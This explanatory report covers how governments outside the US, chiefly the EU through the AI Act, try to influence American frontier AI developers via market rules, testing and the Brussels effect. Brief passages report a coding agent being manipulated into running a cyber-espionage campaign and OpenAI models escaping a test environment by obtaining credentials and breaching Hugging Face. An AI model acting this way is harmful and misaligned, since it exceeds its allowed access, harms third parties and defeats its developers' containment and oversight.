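# How governments outside the United States influence US frontier AI developers

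## Who builds frontier AI, and what other governments can do about it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They can write software, answer medical questions and probe computer networks for weaknesses, among many other things. A few companies train these models, and the leading ones are almost all American, though they have customers all over the world. Governments outside the United States have therefore looked for ways to influence how these companies train, test and release their models. The European Union has relied mostly on law, and the United Kingdom mostly on a government body that tests models with the companies' consent. Other states use whatever bargaining power they have.

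### The companies and their home state

The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose lab Google DeepMind makes Gemini; and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok. Meta and Microsoft also train large models. All of them have American headquarters or an American parent, so the United States is their home state, meaning the state with primary legal authority over them. A US agency can order such a company to stop doing something anywhere in the world, while a foreign government mostly has authority over what the company does in that government's territory.

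From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of the capabilities index kept by the research group Epoch AI came from the United States. The best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The lag may have shortened since. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December 2026, though it used a different measure from Epoch AI's.

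American companies also have most of the money and computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. The United States has 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems.

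Middle powers are states or blocs with real economic or diplomatic weight that do not host the leading developers' headquarters, such as the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Canada. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes their common problem as having to govern models that others built without being able to license the developers.

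Google DeepMind is one of two companies that fit this scheme awkwardly. It began in London, and Epoch AI lists it under both Britain and the United States, but an American company owns it and the people who run it have been moving to California. In August 2026 The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved to Google's Californian headquarters, took over day-to-day control from Demis Hassabis, the lab's co-founder. Hassabis became chairman and stayed in London. Constantin's *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026) noted that Kavukcuoglu reports directly to Google's chief executive. Google isn't leaving Britain, however. In November, Alessi's *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross* (2026) announced that the company plans to buy another building there.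 The British government could in principle regulate what the London staff do, but Google could move the work if it disliked the rules. The government has no comparable power over decisions about Gemini made in California.

Mistral, which three researchers founded in Paris in April 2023, is the opposite case. France and the EU have full authority over it, but it is not at the frontier. When its Large 4 model came out in preview in October 2026, testers ranked it the best model from outside the United States and China, behind open models from four Chinese companies (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). Three more weeks of training improved it. Even so, the finished version scored 41% on a test of coding agents, compared with 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).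 Schwab and colleagues treat Mistral and Canada's Cohere as boundary cases because neither has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations of computing, the threshold for a "frontier" model under Californian law.

### Why a government without a developer cares

The most concrete worry is cyberattack. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into running an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations, including some government bodies. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from finding weak points to sorting the stolen data, while human operators stepped in at a few decision points. The victims' governments had no say over how Anthropic had trained or guarded the agent. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that by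 April 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, was warning that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) found middle powers anxious about their cybersecurity for the same reason.

Woodward and Rogoyski temper this by noting that the attacks they had seen by August 2026 exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. A government can fix many of these without an AI company's help. But Woodward and Rogoyski think AI may now find weaknesses faster than organisations can fix them, which would make basic security maintenance a less effective defence than it used to be.

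Other harms also begin in training. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and safety tuning, which the developer chooses in its home country, but people can generate the images wherever the model is available. A government abroad can punish the people who make them, but it cannot order the developer to change the training data or halt a training run in Texas.

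A middle power probably could not build a frontier model alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concluded that no single middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold a year. Most governments therefore remain customers. Schwab and colleagues observe that many of them care more about getting a fair share of AI's benefits than about reducing its risks. Such governments have reason to be lenient with the companies whose products they want.

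### The law and the public bodies

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and it includes duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024.

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises those companies. The Commission set it up in 2024.

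National AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and research their safety. Britain founded the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Canada and Singapore set up theirs in 2024.

### Three levers

A government can set conditions for selling in its market and penalize companies that don't meet them. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and, in extreme cases, have a model taken off the EU market (Prović 2025, *From Code to Compliance*; Prović works at the AI Office). How much influence this gives a government depends on how much the company would lose by staying out of the market and whether it believes officials will use the penalties.

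**Inspection and testing.** Officials, or experts working for them, examine a model or the company's own safety records, sometimes before the model is released to the public. They may find a flaw the developer missed, or learn something it would rather not disclose. This access is more valuable than it was a few years ago, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the training code, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI. But Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they mapped lacks the power to act on its findings. Prović describes AISI, for example, as a technical partner to the companies, without enforcement powers. Such an institute has to persuade the developer to act or, where its agreement with the developer allows, publish its findings.

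**Rules that others copy.** A government's rules can spread beyond its own market in two ways. Other legislatures may adopt similar rules, so that a company meets the same condition in many markets, or the company may decide that following one standard everywhere is cheaper than following several. When EU rules spread in either way without a treaty, scholars call this the Brussels effect. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) noted that other countries often emulate EU regulation but that experts disagree about how far they will do so for AI. This form of influence is slow, and the government that wrote the original rule has little control over what other countries adopt.

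### Two counter-moves

A company that dislikes a government's conditions can keep its product out of that market or launch there late. Prović mentions providers' threats to delay releases in Europe. Such threats work on officials because their own businesses and voters would go without the product. A company loses nothing by making the threat, but if it follows through, it gives up revenue and leaves its customers to a rival. In the summer of 2025, many firms complained about the EU's new code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, and then signed it. Chatham House took this as a sign that technology companies will complain but mostly try to comply. That seems fair, though the signatures are limited evidence because signing a document is much easier than redesigning a model.

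The home state can also intervene, either by putting pressure on the foreign government or by giving orders to the company. US Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and American officials continued to raise the subject in trade talks. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before providing its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, Woodward and Rogoyski write, so it switched the models off for everyone. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. Anything that foreign partners had negotiated with Anthropic did not bind the US government. Less than two weeks before the order, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy,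 2026), the company had announced that it was extending access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

A company that responds to a foreign government by withdrawing is still bargaining, and a better offer from that government may bring it back. If the company's home state responds by forbidding the sale, the company has nothing left to offer.

### What counts as influence

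A government has influenced a developer if the developer did something that it would not otherwise have done. This counterfactual test is demanding. If a company publishes a plan for managing dangerous capabilities after a new law requires one, but had published much the same plan a year earlier, the law has changed very little. Prović points out that the safety framework in the EU's code mirrors policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written. The code adds detail, such as risk thresholds that a company must fix in advance, and it attaches legal consequences to what had been a promise. One should look for influence in these additions, because a company's signature on the code proves little by itself.

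Nobody can observe what a company would have done without a given rule, so evidence of the rule's effect is always indirect. Useful evidence includes what the company did before the rule, what it does in countries without the rule, and what competitors do when they aren't subject to one like it. Statements by the people involved are of limited help, because officials like to take credit for a change and companies often prefer to present it as their own idea.

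It also matters where a change applies. A developer might alter its product for one market, for instance by writing extra documents for European customers or switching off a feature there, or it might change its practice worldwide. A change in one market is easier to trace to a government because the other markets serve as a comparison, but it does nothing for people outside that market. If the developer changes its practice everywhere at once, far more people could benefit, but no unchanged market is left for comparison.

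Changing how a model is released is different from changing how it is trained or secured. Release covers when a model comes out, who may use it, and what filters and paperwork come with it. Training determines what the model can do, and security determines whether anyone can steal it and whether it stays contained during testing. An incident in July 2026 illustrates why foreign governments should care about more than release. OpenAI was running several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in a test environment that it believed was sealed off. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and got into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Persuading OpenAI to launch its next model a month later, or to publish a longer safety report with it, would not have prevented this.

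## How the rules of a large market spread abroad

The theory of the Brussels effect comes from Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia Law School. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU sets standards for much of the world economy without treaties or help from other governments. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, gave a compact account of the mechanism, and a 2020 book, also titled *The Brussels Effect*, extended the 2012 argument.

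If a foreign company that sells in the EU finds it cheaper to make one version of its product than two, it sells the European version worldwide. Scholars call this the de facto effect, because business practice abroad changes while the law there stays the same. The company now has a cost that rivals that don't export can avoid, so it has a reason to lobby its own government to adopt the European rule. The de jure effect occurs when a legislature outside the EU adopts such a rule.

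Bradford expects that companies would often prefer a different rule but comply because giving up the European market would cost them more. She thinks most of the EU's influence abroad is a by-product of building a single market at home, though critics have accused the EU of regulatory imperialism.

### Bradford's five conditions

A rule spreads abroad only if the market is large, because a company weighs what it would lose by leaving against the cost of adjusting. The same rule can therefore lead one exporter to adapt but not another. Bradford gives the example of an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. Japanese and Korean carmakers, which sold many cars in Europe, adapted to it, while American carmakers, which sold almost none there, changed little.

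To spread its rules abroad, a government with a large market also needs regulatory capacity, meaning officials with the expertise to write workable rules and the power to penalize companies that break them. Bradford argues that several fast-growing Asian economies had large markets but little influence over global standards because they lacked this capacity.

The rules must also be strict to spread abroad. A product that meets the strictest standard will usually meet the laxer ones too, so a company that wants only one version follows the strictest regulator's rules. Until the 1980s, that regulator was often the United States, at least in consumer and environmental protection. The United States could regain that role only by regulating more strictly than the European Union, which it has mostly not wanted to do.

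The fourth condition is that the people or things being regulated can't easily move away, which economists call being inelastic. If the EU taxed financial transactions heavily, traders could move their trading to another financial centre. But Europeans who buy cosmetics or use a search engine will stay where they are, so a company that wants them as customers has to follow the EU's rules.

These four conditions give the EU control only over what companies sell in Europe. For a rule to spread, the product must also be hard to split by market, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. Sometimes the reason is legal. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. Both companies were American and the US authorities had cleared the deal, but it could not go ahead anywhere, because two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes the reason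 is technical, as when Google found it difficult to isolate the data it collected in Europe. Most often it is economic. Dow Chemical announced that it would make all its products to the EU's chemical standard, because separate production lines for different markets would have cost too much.

A large market's rules do not spread abroad when companies can easily follow them in that market alone. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs, carmakers fit different emissions technology for different markets, and a company that pays European wages in Europe can pay lower ones elsewhere. Bradford also notes that technical obstacles to separating markets may not last, since a strict rule gives companies a reason to invent products that are easier to vary by market. This possibility matters a good deal for software.

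### Data protection as the precedent

The standard example of a large market's rules spreading abroad is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. It covers organisations anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), an early forecast of whether EU rules on AI would spread in the same way, collects evidence of the GDPR's reach. It cites a Princeton student's 2019 thesis, which found that 58% of popular websites gave American users two of the law's main rights, to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere. Because the count was made after the law took effect, it doesn't show how many sites would have offered these rights anyway. Pressure from companies on their suppliers is easier to trace to the GDPR.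 Microsoft required all its suppliers to comply with it, and Australian software firms with no European customers of their own had to comply because their multinational clients insisted.

But some companies did separate their European users from the rest. Before the GDPR took effect, Facebook's contracts with all its users outside the United States and Canada ran through its Irish subsidiary, which would have brought almost 1.9 billion people under the law. According to The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR*, the company moved the contracts of 1.5 billion of them, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, away from the Irish subsidiary. Facebook replied that it applied the same privacy protections everywhere. Sarkar was sceptical in *Facebook will move the data of 1.5 billion users*, pointing out that a GDPR fine could have cost the company around $1.6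 billion and that American law left it more freedom. Even if Facebook kept its word, those users could no longer rely on GDPR penalties to enforce it.

WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, more openly treated users inside and outside Europe differently. In January 2021 it required users to accept new privacy terms, and Siegmann and Anderljung report that some of the most criticised parts applied only outside Europe.

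Many other legislatures copied the GDPR. In 2019 and 2020, thirteen countries adopted their first privacy laws and thirteen more updated theirs, nearly all under its influence. Bradford's theory predicts that companies adjust first and then lobby their own governments, but it is less clear that the GDPR spread this way. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* attributes the copying to the legislatures themselves rather than to earlier changes in corporate practice. Siegmann and Anderljung found the company-led process documented for only one EU scheme, on environmental management. Governments had their own reason to copy the GDPR, because the European Commission lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose protection it judges adequate. Japan raised its standards and received an adequacy decision. The draft AI Act contained no comparable reward, so AI rules will probably not spread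 between legislatures as quickly as privacy rules did.

### The conditions applied to frontier AI

Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world AI market. They compared three rough measures: Europe's share of AI spending (about 20%), a Commission estimate based on software sales (22%), and the EU's share of world output (15%). These figures predate ChatGPT, and nobody has a precise figure for frontier models alone. A market share of this size still makes leaving the EU expensive. It may not be enough to make companies follow EU rules elsewhere, because a company with very large sales outside Europe can more easily afford a separate product for those customers.

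The EU's rules may spread more easily when a few companies dominate an industry, because those companies can settle on the same response and none of them loses ground to a rival by complying. Siegmann and Anderljung cite the EU's voluntary code on online hate speech, which Google and Facebook applied worldwide. A similarly small group of companies develops frontier AI.

The evidence on the EU's regulatory capacity is mixed. Anyone can check whether a website has a button for deleting data, but outsiders cannot see how a developer trained and secured its model. Siegmann and Anderljung worried in 2022 that breaches of the AI Act would be harder to detect than breaches of the GDPR, and that the national authorities might lack expert staff. Legislators later made the Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising general-purpose models, which at least puts the scarce experts in one place.

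The EU has stricter rules than the US federal government, as Bradford's theory requires. But for frontier developers, it matters more whether the rules are stricter than what they already do, because a rule that matches their existing practice creates no new practice for them to extend outside the EU.

The fourth condition holds fairly well within Europe. Consumers will not leave Europe to get a better AI model, and a developer can't avoid the Act by training its models outside the EU, because the Act covers imports. A few business customers might move work out of Europe, but Siegmann and Anderljung expect this to be worthwhile only if compliance is very expensive. Customers outside Europe can avoid the Act's effects much more easily. If a developer made its model worse everywhere to satisfy the EU, a customer in Brazil could switch to a competitor that hadn't.

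### What a company can confine to Europe

Whether a frontier model is divisible depends on the rule. Siegmann and Anderljung describe development as a sequence in which a company designs a system, gathers data, trains the model on it, adjusts the model for particular uses, tests it and makes it available through an interface. They call it forking when a rule forces the EU version to separate from the others at some point in this sequence. The earlier the fork, the more work the company has to do twice.

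A rule about training data applies from the start of training, so a developer that wanted to comply only in Europe would have to train a second model. That might have been tolerable in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million to train. Leading models now cost vastly more, and a developer that split its computing power between two of them would probably make both worse.

Security is even harder to divide by region. A developer's most valuable secret is the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and the weights used in Europe are usually the same as those used everywhere else. Better security on a server in Dublin does not help if a thief takes them from a server in Oregon. Keeping a model contained during internal testing is also hard to divide by region, because the testing happens before any European version exists.

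Safety testing falls somewhere in between. A company could test only the model it sells in Europe, but if it found a dangerous flaw, it would also know about that flaw when selling elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung reason that the company may then feel compelled to fix the flaw for all its customers, not least because an American court could later ask why it hadn't. They also mention that a company might instead keep its European product and risk team separate so that problems found there would not count as known elsewhere.

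AI developers can vary features and filters by region late in development, without changing the underlying model. When the EU tightened its rules on driver assistance, Tesla cut back Autopilot in Europe with a software update and left its cars in other regions unchanged. Similarly, an AI developer can identify European users by their internet addresses, then switch off voice cloning for them or run their requests through an extra filter. It can also delay a release in Europe without any engineering work.

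The wording of a rule can affect how early in development a company must separate its EU product from the one it sells elsewhere. Suppose the EU wants models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. If the rule covers only what the model does for European users, a filter may be enough. If the developer must remove dangerous material before training, it has to train a new model. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung considered it an open empirical question how much of a model's behaviour a developer could fix after training. A badly designed rule, such as a requirement to train on European data, could also force developers to build a separate European model, which they would then have little reason to offer elsewhere.

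Some costs also grow with the number of users. Once a company has written technical documentation for the Commission, sending it to customers in Canada costs almost nothing, but a company that applied a European requirement for human reviewers worldwide would have to hire more of them to cover the additional users. Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, according to a 2021 report.

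If this is right, the EU is most likely to change what companies do worldwide in training, security and risk assessment, which the public hardly sees. The effects Europeans notice most, such as a missing feature or a late launch, occur when a company treats its European product separately, and they bring no benefit to people elsewhere.

### The company's choice in numbers

A small calculation shows how these considerations interact. All the numbers in it are invented and stand for millions of dollars a year.

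Let V be the profit a developer makes in the EU before compliance costs, and k the cost of complying there. Applying the EU rule everywhere adds a cost g, which includes any sales lost outside the EU because the product is less attractive. Keeping a separate EU version adds a cost s for the duplicated work. Complying everywhere therefore brings in V − k − g, a separate version brings in V − k − s, and leaving the EU brings in nothing.

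Suppose V is 1,000 and k is 100, and consider three rules. The first requires developers to train models to resist misuse. The second bans a popular feature. The third excludes so much training data that the model becomes noticeably worse.

| | Misuse training | Feature ban | Data exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate EU version (s) | 300 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Extra cost of complying everywhere (g) | 50 | 400 | 950 |
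| Profit from complying everywhere | **850** | 500 | −50 |
| Profit from a separate version | 600 | **880** | −1,100 |
| Profit from leaving | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The developer trains all its models to resist misuse, because a second model would cost six times as much as extending the rule to everyone. It removes the feature in Europe, where the change costs 20, but keeps selling it elsewhere. It leaves the European market when faced with the data exclusion.

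More generally, a company will stay only if V is larger than k plus the smaller of g and s, and if it stays, it will comply everywhere if g is smaller than s. A high s gives the EU influence abroad by preventing the company from splitting its product, but it also removes the cheap way of staying in Europe. The data exclusion comes close to being the EU's greatest success, because if European profits were 1,100 instead of 1,000, the developer would stay and exclude the data worldwide, for a profit of 50.

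The developer could also break the rule and risk a fine. With a turnover of 60,000, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% is 1,800. Ignoring the misuse rule saves 150, the difference between 1,000 and 850, so complying is more profitable only if the chance of a full fine exceeds 150/1,800, or about 8.3%. If the Commission would impose only a third of the maximum, the chance has to exceed 25%. The threshold is far higher for the data exclusion, because the developer's lawful alternative is to earn nothing. It does better by staying and breaking that rule unless the chance of a full fine is above about 56%. A regulator that is slow or reluctant to use its powers will therefore have the most trouble enforcing its most demanding rules.

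This calculation leaves out several things. If a fine came with an order taking the model off the EU market for a year, the developer would stand to lose 2,800, and the threshold for the misuse rule would fall to about 5.4%. Siegmann and Anderljung note that buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the EU's CE safety mark as a sign of quality, so complying worldwide may improve a developer's reputation and bring in sales. Pressure from Washington, however, can make a fine less likely or make complying more costly at home. A company that leaves the EU market may find it hard to win its customers back later. A developer may also choose none of these options and instead lobby to change the rule, or launch late in Europe while it waits to see how officials interpret the rule.

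### Early forecasts and a rival account

Siegmann and Anderljung concluded in August 2022 that both kinds of Brussels effect were likely for parts of the AI Act. They were most confident about medical devices and other products that the EU already regulated for safety. For foundation models, now called general-purpose models, they expected a de facto effect in some cases, depending partly on whether the Act would cover such models and whether compliance would require an early fork. The Commission's original proposal had no rules for these models. ChatGPT appeared three months after the forecast, and legislators added such rules, so the Act does cover them. Whether compliance requires an early fork has no single answer, for the reasons above.

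Alex Engler had made a more cautious prediction two months earlier, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. Engler agreed that factories would standardize on EU rules for machines containing AI, though foreign companies and governments would help write the technical standards. Code is much easier to vary than a production line, so Engler expected a strong effect on software only for services that link users across borders, such as LinkedIn, whose algorithms learn from one worldwide network. A firm that builds separate hiring tools for separate clients would follow the EU's rules in Europe and choose which of them to follow elsewhere.

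A frontier model fits partly into both categories. The developer trains it once for everyone, which makes it resemble LinkedIn, but can tailor the products built on it to each country. Engler's distinction therefore supports roughly the same division as that between early and late forks.

The two forecasts differ on the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Engler predicted that most websites would adopt the notice worldwide, because adding it is trivial. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure, because showing it only to Europeans is trivial as well. In the calculation, g and s are both close to zero, so the outcome depends on whether customers elsewhere like the notice rather than on the cost of compliance.

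Another objection is that no single regulator sets the standard for others. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, draws on the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, who use "experimentalist governance" to describe several governments facing the same problem when none of them knows the best solution. Each government tries its own approach, watches how the others fare and borrows what seems to work. Their rules may converge over time, or stay different where circumstances differ. In this account, the EU learns from other governments as well as teaching them. Crum treats experimentalist governance and the Brussels effect as two points on a spectrum.

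Crum argues in part that companies don't need a single worldwide standard, because AI products are easy to divide and customers can swap one model for another. This is convincing for applications, such as an AI system in a car or a hospital, but weaker for the training and security of frontier models, where dividing the work is expensive and only a few companies are involved.

The other part of Crum's argument, which concerns the Act itself, is stronger. Much of the Act sets procedures and leaves the substance to be decided later. For general-purpose models, it provides for codes of practice that the AI Office develops with experts, civil society groups and the developers themselves. A company that helps write a code will bring to it its own methods and what it has learned in other markets. If the company later follows that code worldwide, it is hard to tell how much the EU and the company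 each influenced the other.

Other scholars also doubt that the AI Act will repeat the GDPR's success. An essay in the Network Law Review predicts that the EU will have limited influence on AI rules, and CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that few countries were copying the Act. This fits Crum's account better than EU officials' hopes for a global standard. It is weaker evidence against Bradford, who stressed from the start that companies often follow EU rules abroad even when local law doesn't change.

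## What the EU AI Act demands of developers outside Europe

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies to companies that offer models in Europe, regardless of where they have their headquarters or trained the models. The EU therefore has authority over every American developer with European customers, but its authority over models they have not yet released is much less certain.

### How an American company comes under the Act

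The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A system is something people can use, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, and the model is the trained component inside it. A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Article 2(1)(a) covers any company that places a GPAI model on the EU market, wherever the company is established (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the amended law). The Act calls that company the model's provider.

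Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company does this, for example, by offering the model to European customers through a programming interface, uploading it for download, or building it into a chatbot that Europeans can reach through a website or an app store. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission follows the guidelines when it enforces the Act, so a company that ignores them is taking a risk.

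A developer can also come under the Act through another company's product. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to an American software firm, which builds it into a program that it sells in Germany. According to the European Commission, the developer is the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU. If it has, the software firm becomes the provider and takes on the duties. A firm that retrains another company's model can also become a provider, normally if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

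Article 54 requires a company from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose AI model on the market there. The representative checks that the company has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps a copy and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the company is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Officials therefore have a contact in the EU, but the Act's fines for these models fall on providers, not their representatives.

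### What every provider must do

Article 53 sets four main duties for providers of GPAI models, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains in plain terms:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including how the company trained and tested it, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
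- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model falls into the Act's category for the most capable models. They must still meet the copyright and training-summary duties.

All these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules for many high-risk AI systems, but did not change the timetable for GPAI models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives December 2027 as the new date for those high-risk rules.

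Most of this is paperwork. The copyright duty could cost much more, because it affects what a company may train on.

### Copyright and training outside Europe

EU law lets companies copy published works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the rights, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. The copyright policy must include a way to find and respect these reservations. Recital 106, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, extends this duty to any provider selling in the EU, wherever the copying for training took place. The stated reason is that no provider should gain an advantage in Europe by following a lower copyright standard elsewhere.

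Lawyers have good reason to doubt that the duty reaches this far. Copyright is territorial, so American law normally governs copying on a server in Texas. Article 53 requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and a company could argue that that law does not apply to copying in Texas. The recital plainly rejects this argument, but recitals are not operative law. Under the Court of Justice's case law, they can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

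The best defence of recital 106 is that it sets a condition for selling a product in Europe, as the EU's rules on toxic metals did for cars built in Japan, and doesn't extend copyright law. On this view, the Commission could fine a developer for having no adequate copyright policy, but a French publisher still could not sue under French law over copying in Texas. This reading seems reasonable, though the Court could decide otherwise.

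If the broad reading holds, the duty is a strong candidate for a Brussels effect, because rules on training data are hard to confine to Europe. For models that were on the market before August 2025, the European Commission does not require providers to retrain them or make them unlearn material where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. Providers must still disclose and justify any resulting gap in compliance.

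### The compute threshold

The Act's heaviest duties apply to GPAI models with systemic risk. Legally, this means the risk that the most capable models could cause harm that spreads widely through the EU, for instance to public health or security. Capability is hard to measure before a model is finished, so Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. That threshold is a tenth of California's threshold for a "frontier" model.

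A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). By this estimate, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens uses about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just below the Act's threshold of 10^25. With 10 trillion tokens, it would use about 1.2 × 10^25 and exceed the threshold. Companies may instead estimate compute from the number of chips they use and for how long.

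The European Commission wants companies to count nearly all the computing that makes the model more capable, including later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even data they throw away. Companies may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities they transfer to a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A distilled model could therefore be very capable and still fall below the threshold.

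The Commission can correct such errors by changing the threshold or by designating a model below it as having systemic risk, if the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced, but the provider has to supply the evidence and keep meeting the duties in the meantime. The Commission will not exempt a model because it has good safeguards, which it treats as a way of managing the risk.

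For the leading American developers, whose largest models are far above 10^25, the exact line hardly matters. It matters more to smaller developers.

### Further duties for the most capable models

The first extra duty is to tell the European Commission that the model exists. Under Article 52, a provider must do so within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the two weeks start then. The Commission could therefore learn of a model months before its release, though the notification need only include the compute figure and how the company calculated it.

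Article 55 then sets four continuing duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", including risks from developing the model. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. And it must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

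Article 55 is broad and does not state how dangerous a model may be before a company has to hold it back, or how good its security must be. Much of that detail is in the code of practice, which most of the large developers have signed. A company that hasn't signed must show by other means that it complies, and the European Commission has warned such companies to expect more questions and requests for access.

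Under the guidelines, "serious incidents" include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company's control. The term also covers events in which a model directly or indirectly causes a death, serious damage to property or the environment, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The phrase "at Union level" limits the duty to risks to Europe. People elsewhere benefit only from measures that a company can't easily confine to Europe, such as better security for the model's weights.

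### How the Commission can enforce the duties

Only the Commission enforces these rules, through the AI Office. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the AI Office has also had exclusive responsibility since July 2026 for AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model. For OpenAI, that means ChatGPT as well as the models underneath it.

The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's duties took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical talks with providers as the Commission's preferred first step, with the formal powers for use when talks are not enough.

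Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents a provider must keep, plus any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must explain its purpose and set a deadline. A provider that refuses, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine for that alone.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can examine a model itself if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance. It can also examine a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In either case, it must first consult a board of national representatives. The provision, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 92*, mentions programming interfaces and source code but leaves the details to later rules.

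The European Commission supplied those details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Officials can ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also tell the company to switch off logging so that it can't watch what they test. Outside experts may do the work, and the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with the company over at least the previous twelve months. These powers go well beyond what a customer or a typical outside tester could expect.

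**Corrective measures.** Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk revealed by an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request can be punished. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission act before it opens formal proceedings. If the Commission finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage, such as damage to health, it can keep the model off the EU market while it investigates.

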